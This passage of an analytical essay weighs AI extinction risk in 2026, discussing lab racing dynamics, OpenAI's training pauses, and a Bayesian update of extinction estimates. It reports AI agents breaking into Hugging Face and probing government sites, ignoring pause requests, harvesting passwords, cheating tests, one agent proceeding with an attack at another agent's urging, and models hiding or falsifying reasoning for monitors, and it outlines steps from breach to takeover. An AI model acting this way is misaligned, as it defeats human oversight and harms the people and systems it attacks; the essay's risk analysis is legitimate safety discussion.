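Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it can take the lead if the rival slows down and would fall behind if only the rival raced. So both race and end up worse off than if they had both slowed down.

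Dina reports that Huang rejected this, telling Klein that nobody was pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. He has a point, since competitive pressure makes restraint harder but not impossible. His appeal to liability also strengthens his case. If a company expected to lose more from lawsuits over an unsafe product than from falling behind, racing would no longer be its best choice, and the dilemma would disappear.

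But the employees were writing about the speed of research, while Huang was answering a question about releasing products. A laboratory could withhold every product and still race to automate its research. Knowing when to hold back is also a problem. One signatory from Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

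OpenAI's conduct since July is the best evidence that a company can slow down on its own. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to safety work. Heath (2026) reported the change in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of that month. On 25 September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

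These pauses disprove the strongest version of the employees' claim, that no company can slow down by itself. But they came after embarrassing public failures, when continuing would also have hurt the companies, so we can't infer from them whether a company would stop for a year because of a danger that only its own researchers could see. We can't count on the American government to insist on a pause either, since President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

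### Models that stay inside the laboratory

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

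Her sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean dozens of employees or thousands. But if the sources are right about the tests, Huang's condition for shutting down a laboratory is close to being met.

One option under discussion is to keep the best models for internal use. This would remove some of the danger, because criminals would not have access to the models and fewer copies would be running in fewer places. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not selling the model responsible. Klein made this objection to Huang's advice not to ship, and the details published by OpenAI strengthen it. Its agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack the company's infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls that customers get, which were stronger than the safeguards in its internal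 tests.

A company that withholds its best model would presumably still use it, above all to speed up its own research. The model would need access to the company's code and computing power for that work, which is where people such as Christiano expect the danger to begin. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

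Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If that becomes common, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after July will be much less useful.

### From a computer breach to extinction

So far the harm has been small. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported any deaths or injuries. The Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies whose sites OpenAI's agents had used, said the agents did not access any non-public information. The Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases.

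The failures were also rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That review missed a fourth incident, so Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. A rate of one in 23,500 is low if people can repair the damage. But at that rate, about 43 of every million similar runs would involve a break-in, which is a lot if even one could do irreversible damage.

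OpenAI's agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent told it to. Most were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to harm people.

Some agents did behave in a way that fits the argument for high risk. They stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Hinton has warned about subgoals of this kind. Stealing passwords for a test is far from killing people for resources, but researchers have now observed agents doing the first.

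For a breach like this to end in extinction, the agents would have to keep running after people discovered them. OpenAI's agents did not, and the company locked away the model's files. The agents would also need a reason to kill people, or a goal whose pursuit killed people as a side effect. They would then need a weapon, or control of enough industry to make the Earth uninhabitable, and they would have to overcome everyone who tried to stop them. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that agents can get out and go unnoticed for days, but they provide almost no evidence about the later steps.

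People mention biological weapons more often than any other means of mass killing. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its risk thresholds for biology, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons.

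Someone with good advice on how to make a weapon may still lack the practical skill to make one. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, and the trial did not test experts.

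### How far this moves an estimate for 2030

The figures for rapid progress from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel imply a roughly 0.01% to 0.06% chance of extinction by the end of 2030. The panel answered before any of these incidents became public, so this estimate is a useful starting point.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change from an estimate of how much more likely the incidents would be if AI were on course to kill everyone by 2030. That ratio can't be very large, because one would also expect faulty sandboxes and agents that cheat on tests from immature software that never kills anyone. A factor of three seems generous, and it would raise the panel's range to between 0.03% and 0.18%, which still rounds to 0%. The factor would have to exceed eight to raise even the top of the original range to 0.5%. Hubinger's and Christiano's September estimates need no such correction,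 because both men already knew about the incidents.

The incidents should do more to lower confidence in Huang's reasoning. Someone who was 95% sure in June that he was right to put the risk at zero, and who accepted 4.4% (the constant-rate version of Hubinger's estimate) if he was wrong, would have put the overall risk at about 0.2%. If failures like these are three times as likely when Huang's argument is flawed as when it is sound, that person's confidence in him should fall to about 86%. The overall risk then rises to 0.6%, just too high to round to zero.

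Evidence about the later steps could justify a much larger change. Examples would be an agent that kept running despite its developer's efforts to shut it down, or a model that crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons.
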